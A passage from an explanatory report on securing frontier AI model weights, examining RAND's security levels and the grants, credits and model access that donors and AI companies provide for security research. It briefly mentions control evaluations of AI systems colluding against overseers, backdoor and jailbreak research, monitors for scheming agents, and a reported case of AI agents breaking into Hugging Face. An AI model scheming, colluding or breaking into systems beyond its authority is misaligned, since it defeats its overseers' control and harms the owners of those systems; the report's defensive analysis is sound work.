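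SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND believed that no combination of standard products and ordinary industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It had excluded measures that depended on novel research, so the remaining work was mostly engineering, such as building isolated networks large enough for training and specialised hardware that could run a model without releasing its weights.

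This work might take five years, and RAND was unsure whether it would happen unless somebody asked for it. Outside funders could help prompt it, but RAND also expected SL5 to require help from national security agencies. Nevo's later proposal for a national sprint and the draft SL5 standard are both meant to make the level achievable sooner.

### Where developers stand now

The 2024 assessment is more than two years old, so companies have had time to carry out the one-year recommendations. It is hard to tell whether they did, because public promises such as Google DeepMind's don't show what a company has built.

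Outsiders have only a rough idea of which levels developers have reached. In 2024, RAND reported that many of its experts believed organisations already had many of the lower-level protections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale to algorithmic insights in 2026, similarly wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at the lower levels. But they also described levels 1 to 3 as steps that companies could probably begin today, which suggests that not all of them had finished. Levels 4 and 5 would demand large sacrifices and perhaps government support.

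Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) were more doubtful in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They acknowledged companies' voluntary commitments but questioned whether self-regulation was adequate, given competitive pressure and inconsistent practices.

None of these remarks places a particular company on the scale. It is reasonable to guess that the leading developers meet most of SL2's requirements, but SL3 is much less certain. A test of the kind SL3 requires would provide better evidence. In such a test, a well-funded outside team receives employee credentials and access to the system's design and code, then tries to reach the weights. Companies have good security reasons not to publish the full results, but they could let a trusted outsider confirm the level.

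A company that claims to have reached a level should also say what it is protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes for insights and give insights a separate scale. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, but announcing only that it had reached level 4 would then be misleading.

### Who paid for the study, and who wrote it

The 2024 report says RAND protects its independence by training staff and screening projects for conflicts of interest, requiring disclosure, reviewing the quality of its work and publishing its findings openly. It also says RAND discloses who funds its published research, but it credits its own funding to unnamed "RAND supporters," a thin disclosure by that standard. One reviewer from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, examined the report before publication.

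Mitch and colleagues say that their 2025 report was funded by gifts from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and other supporters, and by RAND's own income. They add that RAND started the research independently and could spend the gifts on research of its choice, and they give the same assurance about donors' influence as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They do not say who funded the 2024 report.

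Gifts of this kind give a donor less control than a contract for a particular study, but a donor can still influence which subjects receive attention by supporting a research centre that already shares their concern about AI. RAND's assurance is about conclusions, which readers can partly test by checking the report's examples and reasoning.

Dan Lahav, one of the report's six authors, had a more direct interest. The other five worked at RAND, but a footnote gives his affiliation as Pattern Labs, the security-testing company now called Irregular. The 2024 report recommends hiring advanced outside teams to attack companies' systems, and its SL3 requirements call for an elite team with substantial funding. Irregular's web page *Securing AI Model Weights* now promotes the report as the work of "Irregular CEO Dan Lahav with RAND".

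The footnote omits what the company does and whether Lahav held a stake in it. Readers should have had this information. *AI Security Priorities* disclosed much more two years later. There is little sign, however, that Lahav's position distorted the levels. Outside testing is common practice in computer security, and the recommendation came from a study with 32 interviewees.

### How far to trust the levels

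Nobody has measured whether an SL3 system stops a crime syndicate. The scores estimate attackers' chances against a company with SL1 protection, so they cannot measure the risk that remains after the company improves its defences. RAND defines SL2, SL4 and SL5 as able to stop "most" operations of a given kind, without saying how many, and describes SL1 and SL3 only as "likely" to stop their attackers.

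RAND treats a route as infeasible for an attacker when its score is 1, but that score allows up to a 20% chance of success. If ten attackers each had a 10% chance and their results were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that the overall chance rises with the number of attempts, but the levels do not account for it.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed most about the higher levels, which are meant to stop the most dangerous attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts also insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

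Hard evidence would be difficult to collect because the best attacks stay secret. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A study that counted only known break-ins would underestimate what states can do. Expert judgement was therefore a sensible method, though it leaves large uncertainties. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a pass-or-fail standard for companies, so citing a level as a certified rating claims more than the study can support.

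A second limitation is that the study covers theft but not sabotage. Some of the measures help against both, such as requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Limits on output help only against theft, because a saboteur needs to put something in, not take terabytes of data out. The restricted server at SL3 lets authorised researchers upload any code and data. A company could meet the published requirements for protecting its weights and still be exposed to a hidden backdoor.

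AI has also changed what attackers can do since 2024. RAND marked seven attack routes as likely to change very quickly: tricking staff, cracking passwords and the five specific to AI. It did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, for which it scored amateurs 1 and professional opportunists 2. Those scores now look doubtful because defenders found many flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 was released later.

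The scale is still useful because RAND defined its categories by what an operation can do. An amateur whose AI tools match ten experienced professionals belongs in the same category as crime syndicates, and SL3 is still the relevant defence. But far more people may now belong in that category. A company that chose SL2 in 2024 because it expected only opportunists would need to reconsider, although its defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws.

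The categories fit less well when no human carries out the attack, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI agent that works on a developer's own systems may have as much access as a researcher, so SL3's defences against insiders are the closest match. Output limits and two-person approval could restrain such an agent, but background checks and the threat of prosecution would not.

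## Foundation and donor grants for AI security research

Foundations and rich individuals pay for some of the shared security research that no single developer has much reason to fund, and they choose recipients in different ways. Coefficient Giving has its own staff choose, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks panels of outsiders to divide its donors' money. The Hewlett Foundation sets broad themes and gives to universities, think tanks and similar institutions.

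### Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months and was willing to spend much more if it received enough good applications.

Applicants began with a 300-word summary of what they wanted to do. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks, and asked the strongest applicants for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. A short video call could then settle a small grant, while a large one needed more discussion of the staff's main concerns. Staff hoped to decide within about two months of the application, and paid only after legal checks. Typical grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial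 models to a new research organisation.

None of the call's 21 research areas covered protecting model weights from theft. Most concerned alignment, which means making models pursue the aims their developers intend, but a few also matter for security. One area covered jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent. In another, researchers would plant backdoors in models and test whether standard methods could find or remove them, which could help defend against sabotage. Another covered "control evaluations", which test whether monitoring and restrictions would hold if AI systems worked together against the people overseeing them. Such measures resemble RAND's defences against insiders, with the model as the insider. The call also covered removing dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from a model, which would make a stolen copy less useful to a terrorist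 if it worked reliably.

Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of 21 research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, and did not claim that these were the most important ones. Any funder that relies on its staff to judge proposals has this problem, because it is hard to judge work in an unfamiliar field. The call for proposals allowed other subjects but gave priority to the listed areas, so an applicant who wanted to build a tamper-resistant chip would have started at a disadvantage.

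A separate call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, closed on 25 January 2026. Typical grants are $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to a listing on an effective altruism website. The subjects include law, policy, international coordination and technical AI governance, which includes tools for checking how people use AI chips. The listing mentions information security as a relevant skill, but no specific security project or total budget. According to a notice on the page, an AI wrote the listing's summary, so these details are less reliable than the call itself.

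Coefficient Giving also makes gifts for security work outside the two calls, including for the 2025 RAND report by Mitch and colleagues, so the calls alone don't show how much it spends on security.

### How the S-Process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects and assesses applications so that donors can decide where to give. Its main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. His donations also funded the grant of about $2 million that started the fund in 2019.

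Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round closed on 22 April. Each one automatically included a request for a "speculation grant", an early payment that the fund usually makes within a month of approval. People chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers approve these payments. Applicants without a speculation grant are not guaranteed a place in the round. The fund says that more than 95% of the applications it assessed in past rounds had received one, so a security engineer usually has to convince one of these approvers before the fund assesses the project. The figure leaves out everyone who asked for a speculation grant and was refused, so it does not show how likely an applicant is to get one.

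The 2026 call provided for twelve assessors: six for the main track, three for projects that use AI to strengthen freedom and three for projects that use it to help the disempowered. All twelve could support any eligible application. They used the S-Process ("Simulation Process"), which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described after an earlier round.

Each assessor states how much another dollar to each applicant would be worth, given what the applicant has already received. A computer program then allocates money on behalf of each assessor in turn, always to the applicant where that assessor values the next dollar most. The assessors discuss the results and revise their figures, and the program runs again. The figures become final at the end of the last meeting.

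Suppose two assessors, Ada and Ben, have $600,000 to divide among three applicants, in steps of $100,000. They give these invented scores to each further $100,000:

| Assessor | Applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Chip laboratory | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ada | Standards group | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Ada | Alignment team | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | Chip laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
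| Ben | Standards group | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | Alignment team | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The program would proceed as follows:

1. Ada funds the chip laboratory, her highest score at 9.
2. Ben funds the alignment team, also at 9.
3. Ada gives the chip laboratory a second $100,000, which she scores at 7. The standards group would score 6.
4. Ben gives the alignment team a second $100,000, for the same reason.
5. A third payment to the chip laboratory is worth only 5 to Ada, so she funds the standards group at 6.
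6. Ben would have funded the standards group next, but Ada has just done so. A second payment to it is worth 4 to him, so he gives the alignment team a third $100,000 at 5.

The alignment team receives $300,000, the chip laboratory $200,000 and the standards group $100,000. Ben thinks money for the chip laboratory is wasted, but he cannot stop Ada from funding it. If the program had averaged their scores and funded the highest averages, the chip laboratory would have received $100,000 and the standards group $200,000.

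Donors can give assessors different amounts of influence by stating how much they value deferring to each one, much as the assessors value applicants. If a donor gave Ada one turn and Ben five, the chip laboratory would again receive $100,000. Donors can also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't recommend.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its S-Process to favour projects that at least one assessor is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable. In 2025 it recommended $186,000 for Ulyssean, a company that makes security tools for AI. Assessors on the freedom track recommended the whole amount, and those on the main and fairness tracks recommended nothing, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

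This method suits security hardware because few members of a general panel can judge a chip design, and the applicant has to persuade only one member. It also lets one mistaken assessor fund a bad design. Assessors who object can publicly disown a grant by having an asterisk printed beside it, but the grant still goes ahead. The 2025 round gave the panel's average opinion some influence through a simulated extra assessor, which directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

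An S-Process round takes six to eight months, while Coefficient Giving's call aims for about two, although speculation grants ease some of the wait. Applicants also have to reapply for every round and may face assessors with quite different opinions.

### Four security grants in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects donors to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its main 2026 round. Its table of recommendations has no security category, but four recipients clearly belong in one:

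| Recipient | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Level 5 | $34,000 | $405,000 | $439,000 |
| TamperSec | $274,000 | $324,000 | $598,000 |
| Trustless TEE | $344,000 | $830,000 | $1,174,000 |
| Ulyssean | $92,000 | $246,000 | $338,000 |
| All four | $744,000 | $1,805,000 | $2,549,000 |

The four grants make up 4.0% of the round. The fund did not group them this way itself, and other groupings would be reasonable. Only TamperSec's entry mentions model weights, and counting that grant alone would lower the share to 0.9%. A broader count might add Authensor, whose stated purpose is "AI safety evaluation security auditing", the Centre for AI Security and Access, and the Civic AI Security Program. These three received $471,000 in total, which would raise the share to 4.7%.

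Some recipients in the table also have a matching pledge, which donors will pay only if the organisation raises funds elsewhere. None of the four security grants has one. The pledges come to about $9 million, and the round's total of roughly $63 million evidently includes them, because the rows add up to that amount only when the pledges are counted. If no recipient met the conditions for its pledge, the four grants would make up about 4.7% of the remaining money.

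All four grants are for general support, so the recipients can move money between projects as their research develops, but the table does not show how much each project will receive. The grants are recommendations and might not all be paid. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that it might not complete a grant that proved too difficult or slow for the donor to arrange.

The fund's support for security work has been uneven. In 2024 it held a separate round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, secure components that could enforce rules on how AI chips operate. It recommended about $4.1 million, including $461,000 for TamperSec, $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design and smaller sums for several universities. Ulyssean was the only one of the four 2026 recipients on the 2025 list. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center also received a recommendation for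 $1.02 million in 2025, again as general support, which it could spend on many subjects besides the security of weights. A hardware team may need several years to turn a design into a product, and it cannot rely on income that varies this much.

### What the hardware projects are trying to build

Confidential computing uses a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The chip must send a signed report of the software it is running before it can decrypt the weights. If the report matches what the owner of the weights expects, the owner sends the key. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine should see only encrypted data.

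An intruder with physical access to the machine can also attack it in other ways, such as by tapping the connection between the chip and its memory. TamperSec's grant is for "hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection", and judging by its name, it seems to aim to stop physical attacks of this kind. A common method is to surround the equipment with sensors that detect opening or drilling and immediately trigger the device to erase its keys.

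The owner of the weights also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a design flaw, a hidden backdoor or a leaked signing key could defeat the protection in every chip of the same type. Judging by its name, Trustless TEE is meant to provide a sealed area that users can check without trusting the manufacturer. This would matter most to a developer that fears a foreign state has infiltrated its supplier.

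The "verification" that TamperSec and Ulyssean include in their purposes usually means checking another party's claims about how it uses AI chips. For instance, two countries might agree not to train models above a certain size, and each would want proof that the other was complying. The tamper-resistant hardware used to protect model weights could also help here, but the likely attacker would be different. A developer protecting its weights owns the machine and wants to keep outsiders away from it, whereas under an agreement between rivals, the machine's owner has a reason to cheat and all the time and physical access it needs. Hardware that could withstand such an owner should also protect weights well, but it would be harder to build, and a developer that only wants to stop thieves might not need that much protection.

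About 83% of the $2.55 million went to hardware and security tools. The rest went to Security Level 5, an organisation that takes its name from RAND's top security level and is working on a standard for reaching it.

The sums are small for hardware. TamperSec's $598,000 would probably pay a small team for a year or two and cover some prototypes, but mass production would need investors or customers. It helps that the fund's rules allow it to support companies as well as charities, through either a grant or an investment. A grant seems less likely to crowd out private investment in an early prototype with few possible buyers than in a finished product.

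### The Hewlett programme

In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year, $100 million programme on emerging technology and security. In February it had announced $10 million in exploratory grants to institutions including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, and it planned another $10 million through 2026. It is unclear from the announcement whether those sums are part of the $100 million.

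Hewlett's programme has three themes. The first is protecting power grids, water systems, hospitals and the information ecosystem against attacks that use AI. The second is reducing the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing while safeguards are still feasible. The third is helping US states, allied governments and others write rules for these technologies.

Hewlett's $100 million averages $20 million a year, nearly eight times the total of the four security grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. But the money has to cover three technologies, and the critical infrastructure theme concerns defending other organisations from AI. Protecting the models themselves would fit under the second theme, though Hewlett doesn't mention model weights.

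Hewlett's choice of recipients also suggests that hardware will not be its focus. It intends to support civil society organisations, universities, think tanks and independent institutions, which can study how governments should oversee AI security. A university laboratory could design a chip, but a company such as TamperSec seems a less natural fit for Hewlett than it was for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

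With a five-year commitment, a university can hire a researcher and expect to keep them, which is harder with yearly rounds. But the commitment also ties the funder to themes chosen in 2026, and the threats in this field have changed a good deal in two years. Hewlett's themes are broad enough to allow some changes of direction.

### Security beside alignment

Alignment research receives much more than security research from the same donors. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the AI Alignment Foundation and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group together received $2.92 million, more than the four security grants combined, plus $505,000 in matching pledges. Coefficient Giving's $40 million technical call was almost 16 times the total of those four grants, and a single grant at the top of the call's normal range would have been nearly twice that total.

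The gap may have causes other than donor neglect of security. Developers already pay to protect their own weights, while alignment problems that have not yet affected any product may attract less commercial funding. Many alignment projects also need only salaries and access to models, so charities can fund them in full, but they cannot do the same for a secure data centre.

Simulations of larger budgets provide a better test. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran them after its 2025 round and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With another $5 million, Ulyssean would have received $40,000 more and RAND $110,000 more. With another $15 million, the increases would have been $260,000 and $360,000. The larger increase would have more than doubled Ulyssean's total, so the assessors thought it could use more than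 it received. But the two organisations together would have received only about 4% of the extra $15 million. The assessors saw many other good uses for the money, most of them outside security.

The grantmakers' choices depended on who had applied. If few security engineers know about the fund, or if they can easily earn more at an AI developer, a small share for security may reflect a shortage of applicants more than the grantmakers' lack of interest.

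### A small number of donors

Moskovitz, the main backer of Coefficient Giving, provided 71% of the money for the four security grants, and Tallinn provided the other 29%. If a field depends on so few people, subjects that don't interest them may go unstudied, and a change of mind or a fall in one person's wealth could close several organisations at once. Recipients may also hesitate to criticise a donor they cannot replace.

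Funding in the wider round was almost as concentrated. Tallinn was the only donor named in the 2026 call, which put the main round's expected total at $14 million to $28 million. The final table lists about $25 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, before matching pledges. Moskovitz's money made the round far larger and ended its dependence on a single donor, but it also extended the influence of someone who already backed the field's other large funder.

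Security Level 5 looks the most dependent of the four on Moskovitz's money. Without it, the organisation's recommendation would fall from $439,000 to $34,000. The drop might have been smaller in practice, because assessors value each further dollar less once an organisation has received some money. If the process counted Moskovitz's contribution first, Tallinn's would be small for that reason, so the figures don't show how much Tallinn alone would have given.

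One reply to the criticism is that these donors share out the decisions, even though the money comes from only two people. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving's staff turn down can still get a grant by persuading an assessor at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The assessors change regularly, and support from one track was enough for Ulyssean's 2025 grant. This at least partly answers the worry about neglected subjects.

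The S-Process does less to address the worry that recipients depend on the donors' goodwill. The donors still agree on the assessors, decide how much to defer to each and make the final decision on the amounts. They can also give money before the panel has finished. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, before the S-Process recommended $223,000.

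The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it started its matching pledge programme in 2025 to diversify funding and make recipients more independent. Applicants who agreed to take some or all of their money as a pledge got a better score in the S-Process, because a pledge also brings in money from elsewhere. The incentive is sensible, but none of the four security recipients has a pledge in the 2026 table, so the programme has not yet widened their support. A small hardware company might struggle to find matching donors in time, and would then lose the pledged money.

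Open Philanthropy's technical call listed other funders that applicants can turn to, including Schmidt Sciences, a programme of the UK's AI Security Institute and the Foresight Institute. Some of these alternatives are less independent than they appear, because their money can come from the same few donors. Foresight, for example, received $820,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, plus a pledge of $293,000.

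Small donors are a more independent source of funding. Longview, which advises donors and makes grants, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025 for its Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund for projects on global catastrophic risks. When it chooses recipients, Longview considers whether support from many donors would help them show their independence from major funders and industry. This could be valuable to an organisation that writes security standards or inspects AI companies. But the average contribution was only about $690, and the whole fund raised less than Moskovitz gave to the four security recipients, so small donors can't replace an organisation's largest backer.

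The 2024 hardware round is more encouraging, with $2.7 million from Tallinn, $1 million from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and $400,000 from the donor Blake Borgeson. Two years later Moskovitz was the largest donor to this kind of work, so the field has not depended on the same person throughout, although Tallinn paid a substantial share both times. Hewlett could become a large independent source if it decides that protecting AI models falls within its programme.

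### Judging the results

Funders tend to judge their own record favourably. Open Philanthropy says that many researchers have moved into safety research in recent years and produced impactful work. The Hewlett Foundation credits its earlier, decade-long Cyber Initiative with establishing cyber policy as a field. Neither funder gives supporting figures, and neither claim is about protecting model weights.

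The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables list the amounts and purposes of grants but not what recipients later built. TamperSec's second grant is mild evidence that its first went well, since an assessor thought the company worth supporting in 2026, two years after the first grant. But S-Process assessors judge how much good the next dollar will do, so a promising plan could score highly even if earlier work had disappointed.

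A more direct test of a tamper-resistant device would be to pay a skilled outside team to try to break into it and publish whether they succeeded. Donors could make part of a grant depend on the result. The four 2026 recipients could spend their general support on such a test, but none of their grants' listed purposes requires one.

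## Money, computing credits and model access from AI companies

AI companies offer larger sums than the donors in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, but they give much of this funding as credits for using their own models. A hardware team can spend a cash grant on chips, salaries or a break-in test, but it can spend credits only with the company that issued them.

### The AI Safety Fund

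Developers have also given cash through a pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund. It began in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The other backers were Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The total came to more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The fund has given out part of the money in two rounds of grants, the first beginning in April 2024.

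The second round included a call on cybersecurity, which opened in November 2024 and closed in January 2025. Under the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), universities, non-profits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies could apply for grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. The fund expected to support eight to ten projects across this call and another on biosecurity.

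The fund's suggested subjects did not include the protection of model weights. The fund mainly wanted to know how much AI models help hackers and defenders, and one of its preferred methods was the uplift study, which compares people working with AI to people working without it. The measured uplift depends on the comparison group. Suppose novices with an AI model break into six of ten practice systems, novices with only a search engine into five, and novices with no help into one. The model adds five break-ins compared with no help, but only one compared with a search engine. The fund therefore asked for robust comparison groups, such as people with internet access, other tools or an expert coach.

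The AI Safety Fund required applicants to explain how they would handle dangerous discoveries and how other researchers would check their work. It preferred open-source results but accepted limits on access if an applicant could show that full publication risked harm or invaded privacy. It also said it was independent of its funders and that holding critical views of them would not disqualify an applicant.

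In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named eleven recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Together they received more than $5 million, or roughly $460,000 each on average. Judging by the project titles, they fall into three groups:

| Subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Comparing people's security work with and without AI tools |
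| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Hacking risks from AI agents that can operate a computer |
| Biology | California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect protein-mimicking biological threats |
| Biology | Faculty AI | Automated attempts to get dangerous biological help from models |
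| Biology | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Biology | SecureBio | Testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Model behaviour and oversight | Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming by AI agents |
| Model behaviour and oversight | FAR.AI | Measuring the gap between models' safety and their adversaries |
| Model behaviour and oversight | Institute for Decentralized AI | Overseeing networks of several agents |
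| Model behaviour and oversight | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions among groups of AI agents |

The three cybersecurity projects are model evaluations or close to them. They could help a developer decide how well to protect a model, but they will not produce better ways to protect it. Some recipients may have had their money earlier, but the announcement came almost eleven months after the cybersecurity deadline, which is a long time in a field where a new model can make a test out of date within months.

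The fund also changed managers during those months. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, had managed it from the start, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. It is unclear from the announcement which of the two finally chose the grantees. The fund promised independence while Meridian was in charge. The companies' own industry body now runs it, so that promise needs stronger support, such as a published list of selectors from outside the member companies.

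The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to AI safety and security research. Based on the rounded figures, at most about $5 million is left, before subtracting the cost of the first round and of running the fund. Developing a tamper-resistant module would fit that description, but the remaining money could pay for only an early stage of the work.

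### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, has far more to give. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved there in March 2026 to run its work on "AI resilience", according to *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026). In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would publish them soon. The grants covered biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

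He gave no figure for any of the four. There is no reason to expect an even split, which would put about $32 million into each. At the start of October the OpenAI Foundation still linked to the June essay as its latest news on AI resilience.

One large grant is known, $17.2 million to SecureBio to expand a system that looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio also received money from the AI Safety Fund. The $17.2 million is more than that fund's entire second round and about a seventh of $130 million.

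The cybersecurity plans concern other organisations more than AI developers. Zaremba wants to help important institutions that cannot afford strong defences, since large companies can already spend heavily. This avoids some crowding out, because a poor water company would probably not have bought the same protection itself. He also mentions preparing for new security problems that artificial general intelligence will bring, which could include protecting model weights, though he doesn't say so.

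The OpenAI Foundation's model safety programme is more closely related to security standards and evaluations. It funds independent testing, industry standards and basic research, according to *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, an advertisement for the programme's first grantmaker. The grantmaker will investigate possible grants and make recommendations to the board, which decides. They will also identify new organisations that are needed and help start them, so the foundation could do much more to shape the field than choose among applicants.

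The board that approves these grants has a financial interest in OpenAI. The foundation's shares were worth roughly $130 billion in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The grants-information company Granted AI puts the stake at 26% and notes that the foundation and the company share board members. If a standard delayed OpenAI's next model, the company's value might fall by 1%, which at the December valuation would cost the foundation about $1.3 billion, ten times the grants that Zaremba announced.

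The board may still fund such work. The foundation's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the board. But an evaluator who hopes for a grant knows where the foundation's wealth comes from, and may soften a report unasked. The foundation could reduce this risk by selling some of its shares, or by giving an outside body a fixed sum for evaluations and letting it choose the recipients.

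Anthropic may create a similar fund. In October 2026 it planned to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if shareholders approved the plan after its stock market listing, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*. If the fund kept the shares, it would have the same conflict.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's largest gift to outside security work so far is access to Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model it withheld from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered up to $100 million in usage credits to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to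 the Apache Software Foundation.

Most of the named partners can afford their own computing, but nobody could buy Mythos Preview at the time, so access was worth more to a large partner than the credits. If Anthropic had already been selling the model, credits for Microsoft would clearly have crowded out the company's own spending.

Many open-source maintainers look after widely used software without a security team, so a model that reports hundreds of flaws leaves them with hundreds of repairs to make. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* warned of a "tidal wave" of newly discovered flaws. Credits can help maintainers write fixes, but someone who knows the software has to check the fixes, and that person needs time or money. Anthropic offered up to $25 in credits for every dollar it offered in cash.

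In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reported that the project had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. By October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, found between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500. The October open-source figure may be lower than May's because it counts only verified flaws.

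Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate is shaky because the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer. The count also doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed or would have found with other tools. Anthropic saw repairs as a bottleneck and, according to The Hacker News (2026), urged developers and network defenders to release and install fixes faster.

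Some of this work protects AI developers too. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and combined them to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. An intruder in a developer's data centre could have used the same flaws to get closer to the model weights, and fixing the flaws closed that route for every developer.

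Partners agreed to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also published cryptographic hashes of documents describing flaws that still needed fixing. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can work out the document's contents from it. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the finding existed when Anthropic published the hash.

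Anthropic decides who gets access through Glasswing. When it expanded the project in June, it said that it planned to give priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, and that safeguards good enough for a general release did not yet exist. In October it merged Glasswing with another access scheme into a three-tier programme. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the second, which adds authorised break-in tests. The least restricted tier is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic vets its members with the US government, according to CNA.

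### Credits from OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines

OpenAI's programme began with $1 million for defensive uses of AI, which it planned to award in increments of $10,000 as credits or cash, SecurityWeek reported. In February 2026 it added $10 million in credits and turned the programme towards "large-scale deployment of our models", according to a copy of the announcement in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. That purpose is closer to finding users for a product than to funding research, although the users may still benefit.

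In September 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models and products, together with training, technical support and partnerships, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) lists water systems, electricity providers and local governments among the intended users. OpenAI plans to provide the access over six months, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*.

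The $1 billion is not comparable to a $1 billion grant, because a subsidised customer may still have to pay part of the price, and a town whose only computer technician is overworked may be unable to use much of the access. The training and technical support could matter more to such a town than the model.

Amazon gives researchers more freedom, but on a much smaller scale. Its 2026 awards offered up to $80,000 in unrestricted cash and up to $40,000 in Amazon cloud credits, according to *Call for Proposals, AI for Information Security (Spring 2026)*, an AI-written listing on an effective altruism website. Applications closed in May, with decisions due in August. Amazon said it would judge proposals on scientific quality and potential impact. The subjects included detecting intrusions, finding software flaws and securing AI models, so this is one of the few company calls open to work on protecting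 model weights.

Thinking Machines, a company that releases open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training and adapting models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests subjects that suit a developer of such models, including whether training can improve a model's defensive skills more than its offensive ones, and whether safeguards can survive further training by someone who wants to remove them. Because the base models are public, another laboratory could download them and repeat an experiment without asking Thinking Machines, which it could not do with Mythos Preview.

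### What a credit costs the company that gives it

The price of using a model covers the cost of answering each question and helps pay for training and staff, as well as providing profit. Training and staff costs hardly change when a research team joins the existing customers, so giving away credits can cost a company less than their face value.

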